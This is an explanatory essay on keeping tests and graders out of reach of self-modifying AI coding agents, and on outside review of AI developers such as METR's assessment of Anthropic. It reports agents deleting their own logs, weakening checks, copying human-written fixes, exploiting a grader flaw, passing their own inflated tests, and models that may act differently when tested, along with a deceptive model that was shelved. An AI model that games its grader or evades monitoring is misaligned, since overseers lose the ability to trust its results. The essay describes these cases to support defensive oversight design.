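Trials that stop early for benefit tend to report effects that are too large. Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010), in *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, compared 91 such trials with 424 trials that studied the same questions but did not stop early. The relative risks in the stopped trials averaged 0.71 times those in the other trials. If a treatment really reduced risk by 20%, a stopped trial would typically report a reduction of about 43%. The exaggeration was largest in trials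 with few events, and formal stopping rules did not remove it.

That comparison probably overstates the problem, because trials that happened to have weak early results were more likely to continue. It also measures the effect of stopping, not how well the committees judged, and many decisions to stop may have been right even though the estimates were too high. Better evidence is hard to get, since committees deliberate in private and nobody learns what would have happened if they had decided differently. The case for DMCs therefore rests more on the known harm from leaks and conflicts than on proof that committees decide well.

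### What a self-modifying system would need

A committee could not meet to review each of the coding agent's 100 daily changes, and most of them would not deserve its attention. A program can make routine decisions under the written rule, while a small group of reviewers meets on days 50 and 100 and whenever the agent does something dangerous. Together, the program and the reviewers would need to perform these functions.

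| Function | In a clinical trial | For the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the comparison | Independent statistical group | A program that the agent and its developers cannot edit |
| Weigh benefits against harms | DMC | Reviewers who see scores together with deleted files and exposed passwords |
| Apply planned changes | DMC or adaptation committee | The program extends a test only under the written rule |
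| Respond to outside news | Sponsor that has not seen the comparison | A developer who has not seen the current scores |
| Limit what leaves the room | A short recommendation | Acceptance or rejection, without scores |
| Stop the run | DMC recommends and sponsor decides | Reviewers stop it, and the developer can then ask to restart |
| Keep a record | Minutes and archived data | A log of every result and everyone who saw it |

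The reviewers should have more power to stop a run than a DMC has to stop a trial. Ending a trial by mistake can deprive patients of a useful drug for years, whereas pausing the coding agent for a day does little harm. As under the protocol, they still could not accept a change that failed its test.

The reviewers' pay should not depend on how many changes pass or how soon the agent goes on sale. If the developer uses a language model as a reviewer, it should be a different model from the one that proposes the changes, because a model checking its own work may miss the same faults again. The developer also has to hide the test tasks from the agent. Outside evaluators of AI companies need enough access to check that the reviewers are independent.

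An open report could give the developer the numbers of completed tests, crashes and computing hours without showing which version was ahead. That would be enough to fix a broken test server. If the developer needed the details of a failure to repair the agent, the reviewers could release that task and remove it from the hidden pool used to test later candidates.

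## Keeping the test out of the system's reach

Confidentiality in a clinical trial restricts what people know. A self-modifying agent needs a stronger barrier because it runs commands and edits files, and so may be able to change its test as well as read it. The coding agent's figures are again hypothetical.

### What has to stay outside

Shah and Kathrotia reduce their safety advice to one rule: the part of the system that can change must never control its own permissions, grader or logs. The coding agent's hidden tasks and error budget need the same protection.

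| Kept outside | What the agent could otherwise do | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tasks | Store the answers in its prompt | Keep the tasks off the proposer's machine, and add grading tests only after an attempt ends |
| Grader | Weaken a check or suppress an error | Run a read-only copy outside the agent's workspace |
| Logs | Delete the record of a forbidden action | Use storage that accepts new entries but no edits |
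| Error account | Reset the count and regain a spent allowance | Let a separate program charge each attempt before the test starts |
| Permissions | Give its successor wider access to files or the network | Never let a new version have more access than the one before |

Some of these risks have already appeared in practice. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which commercial coding agents could delete their own logs, and in which agents looked up the human-written fix in a project's version history instead of solving the problem.

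Written instructions are a weak substitute for these barriers. In Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, one version of an agent was instructed not to finish with an empty or untested change. On 20 tasks from an unfamiliar project, it did so six times, while the original agent, which had no such instruction, did so three times. A version whose code blocked the agent from finishing that way never did so.

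In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) used several of these safeguards while letting language models rewrite the code that ran them. The model proposing changes saw the scores and the grader's output for training tasks, but the system ran the held-out tasks only after the rewriting was over. In the evaluations, the reference answers and grading tests were added to the agent's environment only after it had finished. A script flagged suspicious runs for other agents to check, and those agents confirmed no cases of cheating, though they could have missed some. The precautions took little effort and did not prevent useful changes. Two of the four models gained about five points on the held-out tasks.

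### Agents that write their own tests

Many self-modifying agents write some of their own tests, because nobody has time to write a new specification after every change. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when agents also use those tests to decide which changes to keep.

Seven language models wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, the model could edit both the program and the tests used to judge it. The researchers separately measured how well the program played in hidden games, where the controls behaved slightly differently, for example by sometimes repeating an action. The models never saw these results.

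With no other protection, all 35 combinations of model and game ended with a self-score of at least 0.70 out of 1, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5's self-score was perfect in every game, but its Pong program lost by the maximum 21 points and its Seaquest program scored zero.

Agents can fail without intending to cheat. Some never found a useful strategy. Others found one but later overwrote it, and their tests changed to contain the same mistakes as the new program.

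Guo and colleagues propose a remedy called SEAL, the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent still writes tests for its own use, but a hidden audit compares the candidate program with the current one on game starts that the agent cannot see. If the candidate does clearly worse, the system restores the old program and its tests. The agent learns only whether the audit accepted the change.

The researchers compared six conditions on Breakout, with three random seeds for each model. The table averages the results over six models. Random play scores 1.7, and a human player scores about 30.

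| Condition | Average score | Models that did better than with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9.1 | not applicable |
| The agent may only make its tests stricter | 7.3 | 2 of 6 |
| The candidate must beat a trivial program | 6.1 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent's own tests decide, and the incumbent stays if the candidate fails | 9.6 | 2 of 5 |
| SEAL | 21.5 | 6 of 6 |
| SEAL, with the audit scores revealed | 15.4 | 5 of 6 |

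The fourth condition has only five models because one ran out of time. In three other games, SEAL improved the final score in nine of 12 comparisons and made no difference in two. Both ties were in Pong, where two of the four models lost by the maximum margin with or without SEAL.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that uses only evidence visible to the agent. If the probability of anything the agent can observe differs by at most ten percentage points between good and bad changes, the gate's rates of false rejection and false acceptance must add up to at least 90%, however it weighs the evidence. An outside audit helps only if it tells good and bad changes apart better than the agent's own evidence does.

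### How much the hidden audit adds

The six conditions did not all allow the same number of proposals, so SEAL might have won partly by searching more. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller Breakout comparison in which four models made equal numbers of proposals. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with the agent's own gate and 15.4 with SEAL.

Agents using their own gate therefore achieved about 80% of SEAL's gain in this comparison. That gate, like SEAL, keeps the incumbent when a candidate fails. All three groups reached similar peaks, but the unprotected agents finished an average of 6.9 points below theirs, while the other two groups lost half a point or less.

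In the larger experiment, by contrast, the agent's own gate gave no benefit on average, and SEAL scored 12 points higher with the same five models. Both experiments are small and their results vary widely between runs, so it is uncertain how much the hidden audit adds beyond retaining the incumbent. Developers should retain the incumbent in any case, because doing so takes little effort.

The evidence for hiding the audit scores is suggestive. With five of the six models, SEAL did better than the version that revealed the scores, and with the sixth it tied. But one model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, accounts for about 60% of the difference, and its results varied widely across three runs.

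Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, tested the same question with a deliberate attack. An attacker who saw every score on a reused audit overfitted it in all 20 runs, by about twice the threshold for a successful attack. Rounding the scores reduced the overfitting to zero, and drawing a fresh subsample for each score kept it below the threshold.

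SEAL's audit can still rank two versions in the wrong order. In one run, the second accepted change raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while the score in the separate hidden games fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL also allows small losses and uses no formal statistical test, so losses could add up over several accepted changes, as they can under any noninferiority rule.

### Why a yes or no still gives something away

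A gate that answers only "accept" or "reject" still reveals something about its tasks. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much this could matter in the worst case. Imagine a test of n yes-or-no questions and a participant who only guesses. About half of the random submissions will score above 50% by luck, and a one-bit answer identifies them. Each contains slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and these small surpluses add up when the participant combines the submissions. After k answers, the combined submission can score above 50% by an amount proportional to

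√(k/n),

although the participant knows nothing about the subject and would still get half of any new questions right.

By a rough calculation, 100 answers could inflate a score by about 20 points on a test of 100 questions, 4 points on one of 4,000 and less than 2 points on one of 20,000. With 400 answers, the inflation on the two larger tests would roughly double.

A coding agent is unlikely to reach this worst case, since random guesses rarely solve programming tasks and an ordinary proposer is not trying to decode the test. How much the gate leaks also depends on its rule. With a fixed pass mark near the typical score, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so every answer is informative. If a submission must beat the best score so far, most answers are a predictable "no", because 100 random submissions would set only about five records. A rule like SEAL's, which accepts anything not clearly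 worse, may reveal more because neither answer is predictable.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's Ladder runs a public leaderboard while revealing little about the hidden test. It publishes a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set margin. Suppose the best score is 60% and the margin is two points. A submission that scores 61% gets the reply "60%", so the submitter cannot tell whether it did slightly better or much worse. A submission that scores 64% gets its real score, which becomes the new best.

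The error in the published best score is at most of the order of

(log k / n)^(1/3),

even if participants adapt each submission to the earlier replies. If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, this expression grows by about a quarter. Under the attack with random guesses, the error of a leaderboard that publishes every score can grow tenfold.

Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a test with 4,000 hidden labels. An ordinary leaderboard showed a large false gain, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition on the website Kaggle, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original leaderboard, so the protection did not noticeably harm an honest contest.

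A gate that requires a clear gain over the best version so far and reveals only its decision reveals no more about the test than the Ladder does. That protection weakens if several participants pool the results they receive. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a guarantee for the Ladder that requires the number of test cases to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel copies of the coding agent, or restarted runs, would act like extra accounts unless the gate used one shared history for all of them.

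Detailed feedback also weakens the protection. If a gate returns separate verdicts on Python, Java and speed, a candidate that is not the best overall can still be the best at something, so more of the submissions produce an informative answer. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that with a fixed number of criteria, the required test size grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. As the number of criteria rises, it can become proportional to the square root of the number of submissions, so a hundred times as many submissions would then need ten times as many tasks.

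Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. In one version, the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it revealed the task scores of each submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The gap between scores on reused and held-out questions, measured at the 90th percentile of trials, averaged 4.1 points with overall records and 8.4 points with task scores. These attacks used thousands of submissions, and they leave open how often ordinary development causes this problem. Still, the coding agent's gate can avoid much of the risk by combining its score and safety checks into one verdict.

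### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed another remedy, a program called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the hidden data. It compares an analysis's result on the data the analyst can see with its result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it only confirms that they match. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden-data result with random noise added.

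Suppose a change gains 6 points on the coding agent's development tasks. If it gains about as much on the hidden pool, the reply is "confirmed", and an honest proposer learns little because it expected that result. If it gains only one point on the hidden pool, the proposer learns from the reply that the change relied on quirks of the development tasks. This is useful, but the proposer also learns something new about the hidden pool.

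Thresholdout therefore limits how many such mismatches it will report. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as the number of mismatches grows no faster than the square of that size. This suits a developer whose changes usually carry over to new tasks, but a proposer that constantly overfits will reach the limit and need new hidden tasks.

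A related method uses counting instead of noise. Like the correction for repeatedly updated medical software described earlier, it divides the error allowance among all the sets of replies the proposer could have received. Ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so a 5% limit on the next test would leave about 0.005% for each.

### Paying for reuse in advance

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, turn this counting argument into a gate called REUSE. It tests every candidate on the same hidden tasks and tells the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any. The error budget covers every history of acceptances and rejections that could have occurred. If the proposer submits one candidate at a time, attempt t after p acceptances receives an allowance of

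α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)],

where α is the budget for the whole run and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to place p acceptances among the earlier attempts. A history with few acceptances has fewer alternatives than one with many, so it costs less.

For the coding agent, with α at 5%, the first test would need roughly 1,200 tasks for 80% power to detect a four-point gain. A test on day 50 after five acceptances would need about 8,100, and one on day 100 after ten acceptances about 13,000. Every test could reuse the same 13,000 tasks, whereas drawing new tasks for each test under the protocol would take 220,000 in total. But if all 100 tests used the full set, they would require more computing, because both versions together would make 2.6 million attempts instead of 440,000.

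Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest from map data. A small language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds. With 2,000 reused examples, a greedy rule accepted about 390 changes over all the runs, and 75 of them did not help on separate data. REUSE accepted about 96, and all of them helped on that data. Both methods improved the program's accuracy by 7.0 points.

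The experiment does not show that the correction for reuse was necessary. A simpler gate without it, which divided its budget equally among all possible tests, also made no false acceptances. That gate gained only 2.4 points with 2,000 examples, but 6.9 with 10,000. Counting histories only makes a gate stricter, so REUSE's advantage over the simpler gate probably came from its much larger allowance in the first rounds, when large improvements were still available.

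### When to replace the hidden pool

Sun and colleagues leave periodically refreshed test sets to future work, so there is no standard formula for when to replace a hidden pool. One approach is to cap the number of answers in advance so that the worst-case bias stays below the smallest gain that matters. By this standard, the coding agent's pool of 20,000 tasks could last for 100 answers, because the possible bias, roughly estimated at less than two points, is below the four-point target. With 1,000 tasks, the possible bias after 100 answers would be about seven points, so the pool would need replacing after about 30.

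The developer can also keep a reserve of tasks that no gate has used. On day 50, both the current version and the original would attempt 2,200 of them. If the current version's lead is much smaller on the reserve than on the hidden pool, the pool is no longer a fair test. But if the two versions get different results on 30% of tasks, the lead measured on the reserve has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so a small difference between the two leads is weak evidence that the pool has become unfair. Once the developer acts on the result, the tasks used for this check are no longer a fresh reserve.

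Some events call for replacing the hidden tasks immediately, whatever the number of answers. If the log shows that the agent opened the folder of hidden tasks even once, the agent could have stored the answers. The pool also needs new tasks when users start asking for different work. The developer can move the old tasks to the development set, where the proposer may study them freely.

### A well-hidden test can be wrong

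Isolating the grader keeps the system from changing what is measured, but it does not correct the grader's mistakes. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) describes a system that improves the written instructions, or skills, given to an agent. Before the run, one agent sorts the tasks into training, validation and test sets. Another agent, the evolver, then writes the skills on a machine that receives only training material, the training attempts and their scores. Without this separation, the evolver could raise the test score by moving difficult tasks out of the test set.

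An earlier version of the system found a defect in the grader for a spreadsheet benchmark. A spreadsheet file stores each formula with its last calculated value, and the grader compared the stored values with the expected ones without recalculating the formulas. The evolver wrote a skill that told the agent to repair the text of a formula but never to recalculate it. Hiding the tasks better would not have helped, because the evolver was exploiting a flaw in the grader. Huang and colleagues' current grader recalculates every formula. They recommend checking the grader before a run begins; changing it during the run raises separate problems.

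With the repaired grader, the new skills raised the number of successful attempts on the held-out spreadsheet tasks from 81 to 126 out of 312. After two rounds of editing, the number of training tasks that the agent solved on all three attempts rose from 10 to 36 out of 57. On the validation tasks, which the evolver never saw, the number solved on all three attempts rose only from 5 to 10 out of 57. This isolation made it possible to see that much of the training gain did not carry over.

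EvoSkill v2 has no gate. It keeps every set of skills and relies on the evolver to undo bad edits, partly because a gate with few tasks can reject good changes by chance. Without a gate, the hidden tasks influence no decisions during the run, so nothing leaks from them. But this approach would be a poor choice for changes that could do lasting damage before the next round.

Even if the test is hidden, a system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use. A system allowed many attempts may also eventually get a bad change past a fixed test. Limiting the number of attempts and monitoring changes after installation reduce these risks but do not remove them.

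### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Even a perfect measure of quality would not make a perfect gate possible in every case. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that a gate that is a computer program and always reaches a decision cannot accept every real improvement and reject everything else, for all possible programs. They have checked the proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

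The proof constructs a candidate that refers to itself. Suppose a program counts as good if it eventually outputs 1, and the incumbent outputs 0. The candidate contains a copy of the gate and uses it to compute whether the gate will accept the candidate. If so, the candidate outputs 0, and the gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement. If not, the candidate outputs 1, and the gate has rejected an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a result about programs that refer to their own code, guarantees that this candidate exists.

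Adding randomness does not help. If a gate tossed coins and had at most a one-third chance of error on every candidate, another program could work through all the possible coin tosses and take the more likely answer. That program would be the perfect gate that the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code is a useful defence against a particular proposer because it can stop that proposer from building the troublesome candidate, although the proposer may learn to predict the gate from its repeated answers. A universal guarantee would still be false, because the candidate exists even if the proposer cannot build it.

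The theorem concerns the worst case over all programs, so it does not show that ordinary systems cannot improve themselves or that their gates are useless. A gate could correctly judge every change that a real coding agent ever proposes. Either half of the guarantee is also easy to achieve alone. For example, a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad change. The theorem also does not cover a gate that consults a person.

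Moser and colleagues show that time limits restore a weaker guarantee. If the gate runs a fixed number of candidates, each under a fixed time limit, it can test them all and find one with a higher test score whenever one exists. The self-referential trick fails because the candidate would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes longer than the candidate's own time limit.

This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and that score can rise while the agent gets worse. Suppose the original coding agent can solve all ten tasks in a test but needs 40 minutes for each. With a 30-minute limit, it scores zero. The first change lets the agent solve one task within the limit but leaves it unable to solve another at all. The score rises to one, so the gate accepts the change, although the agent can now solve only nine tasks. After five such changes, the agent scores five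 out of ten, and those five are the only tasks it can solve, no matter how long it runs.

The loss in this example occurs beyond the time limit, where the gate does not test, even though no candidate refers to itself or tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the evaluation occasionally with a larger limit. The coding agent's comparisons with the original version on days 50 and 100 could allow two hours per task, which would reveal the lost abilities. It is an open question how much damage could build up between such checks if the proposer adapted to their schedule.

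## Outside review of AI developers

A large AI developer increasingly resembles a self-modifying system, because its models write much of the code and help run the experiments that produce the next models. The developer also runs most of the tests and decides what to tell the public. How far an outside reviewer can correct for this depends on who chooses and pays the reviewer, what raw evidence it sees, what it may publish, and whether it can stop anything.

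By these standards, a clinical trial's data monitoring committee is less independent than it may seem, because the sponsor picks its members, pays them and can reject their advice. But the committee sees the full results for each arm of the trial.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse data.

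Anthropic showed METR records that outsiders rarely see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of these records, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used for each stage, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of them.

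METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The evidence that readers can examine comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's main estimate is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz points out that without the unreleased models, someone could argue that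 progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for the result.

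### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration.

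METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This makes the redactions more serious, because readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to do so "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked the company for the full report in late November. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne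 (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee.

### The August risk report

METR also compared Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

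The public version made an uncertain estimate sound clearly below the threshold, though its wording was not false. Only someone who had read both versions could have pointed this out, so it is the best evidence in this case for giving outsiders access.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but suggests that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

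Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR had already concluded from METR's report and the policy that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

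The two grounds lead to the same result under the policy, but an observed crossing would also raise the question of when it happened and whether the August report had missed it. A written decision rule could have avoided some of this ambiguity. For example, the policy could count a factor of two as reached unless the evidence rules it out. With an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, a factor of two would then count as reached, however the company described the estimate of 1.97.

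### Release decisions inside OpenAI

METR could describe problems at Anthropic but had no power to delay a model. OpenAI itself made its most consequential safety decisions of 2026.

On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

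OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the controls the company has since added. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

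These decisions show that a developer can act quickly against its short-term commercial interest. An internal team knows the systems well and doesn't need to negotiate for access. But outsiders learn much less about the cases in which the company considered stopping and went ahead than about those in which it stopped. They also cannot tell how close the released model came to failing the same tests. The shelved release is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's review can affect what it releases, but weak evidence of how strict the company's standard is.

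OpenAI has allowed some outside investigation. In August 2026, METR published a report on how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says the report withheld the investigators' prompts and code but gave enough evidence for a careful reader to interpret the incident about as well as its authors could.

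### FrontierMath

An earlier dispute shows how a developer's access to a test can cast doubt on a good result. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original and very difficult mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, whereas earlier models had solved fewer than 2%.

Epoch AI did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the benchmark until around the time of that announcement. Its contract had prevented it from saying so earlier, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. In January 2025, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and their solutions. Epoch AI was preparing about 50 more problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the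 benchmark.

The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This does not show that OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But because OpenAI had the answers, outsiders had no simple way to rule out cheating.

A separate set of 50 problems is a useful but rough check. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A model that had gained five points from seeing the other solutions could easily score the same on both sets.

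The table compares these arrangements with a trial's monitoring committee.

| Reviewer | Who chooses and pays | Raw evidence | What it may publish | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial's data monitoring committee | The sponsor | All results for each arm | Nothing during the trial, apart from its advice to the sponsor | Recommends, and the sponsor decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic gives access and free model use, but no payment | Extensive internal records, subject to refusals | Its conclusions, and evidence that Anthropic does not redact | None |
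| OpenAI's internal review | OpenAI | Internal tests and training records | Whatever OpenAI chooses | OpenAI can delay a release or pause training |
| Epoch AI with FrontierMath | OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems | Results of its own tests | Its own evaluations, although the contract delayed disclosure of the funding | None |

The committee and METR differ most in what happens after the review. A drug company must eventually show its data to a regulator that can keep the drug off the market. Anthropic's redactions have no end date, and the company can train or use its next model without any regulator accepting METR's findings.

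### What the law requires

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The law, SB 315, requires an audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but do not require independent audits.

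An annual audit can check whether a company follows its procedures, but it is slow for a system that changes every day. The coding agent could start and finish its run of 100 changes between two audits. The auditor would then have to rely on the logs, so it matters whether the agent or its developers could have edited them.

In the EU, the AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most capable ones. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. The code asks them to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such a model. It makes exceptions if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the provider searches in time but cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is practical while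 evaluators are scarce, but it could weaken the incentive to train and pay more of them.

The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict it or withdraw it from the EU market. Under the Act as adopted, these enforcement powers applied from 2 August 2026. They make the EU's role closer to FDA's than any private evaluator's is. But the Act's duties are tied to placing a model on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research, the kind of use the METR assessment was about, may escape them.

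Since 2024, two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, have also tested several companies' models before release under voluntary agreements. Developers do not pay the institutes' staff, and the institutes can handle classified information. However, the agreements do not let them block a release, and a company can limit what it shares. Government bodies also draw on private expertise, and METR lists the UK institute as a partner and gives technical assistance to the EU's AI Office.

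### Proposals for auditing standards

Auditors need a standard to check against, and there is no agreed standard yet for the most serious AI risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels so readers would know how thorough an audit was. The levels would range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

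After reviewing an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR said that its own methods would not be robust against a developer that was trying to game the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, and how both sides revised their documents. Such an exchange can correct honest mistakes, but a reviewer who works from documents that the company selected may never learn what else exists.

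In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic began giving METR this access the next month. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

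Cotra thinks much of this discussion is premature. Developers' safety claims are often too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy methods that work, independent scientists could challenge the conclusions, and the public could judge which evaluators do good work.

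The argument is persuasive for broad claims such as "this model poses low risk", but an auditor can already check narrower ones, such as whether the coding agent's gate ran every test it recorded, whether the error budget carried over after a restart and whether the agent had write access to its grader. Without these checks, there is little reason to trust the agent's reported test results, though the checks do not show that the agent is safe.

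### Conflicts of interest and selective disclosure

A developer that controls the evidence can mislead people without publishing anything false. Suppose a company has ten independent indicators of how much AI speeds up its research. The true factor is 2.0, and each indicator has a typical error of 0.4. If the company published only the five lowest, their average would be about 1.7. A reviewer would notice the selection only if they saw all ten.

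Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to restrain Anthropic. Some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and METR works in a building that also hosts some AI lab staff. METR disclosed these ties, but Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify some of its staff. Gyges also objects to Amodei's comparison with supervisors who work inside banks, because a bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority.

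The objection about authority is correct. METR depends on Anthropic for access, and a reviewer that wants to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism. The evidence on METR's judgement is more encouraging. It publicly criticised the February and August risk reports, and it disclosed how much its November conclusions depended on hidden evidence. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing Anthropic would probably not have done so.

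Published criticism is imperfect evidence if the company could have blocked it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither. Even an unused veto creates doubt, because readers cannot know that a company has suppressed a review unless the reviewer is free to say that it exists.

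### Security, speed and scarce expertise

Some secrecy is necessary. A report on whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon should not reproduce the model's most useful answers. Hidden test tasks also lose their value once they are public. Anthropic argues that details of its computing and training are commercially sensitive, and that some safety information could help malicious actors.

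The claim that disclosure would speed up other developers is partly a safety argument. If AI is advancing too fast for companies to control, publishing methods for faster research could make the problem worse. But a company protecting its lead would make the same claim, and the public cannot tell the two motives apart. Byrne told Anthropic that its reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

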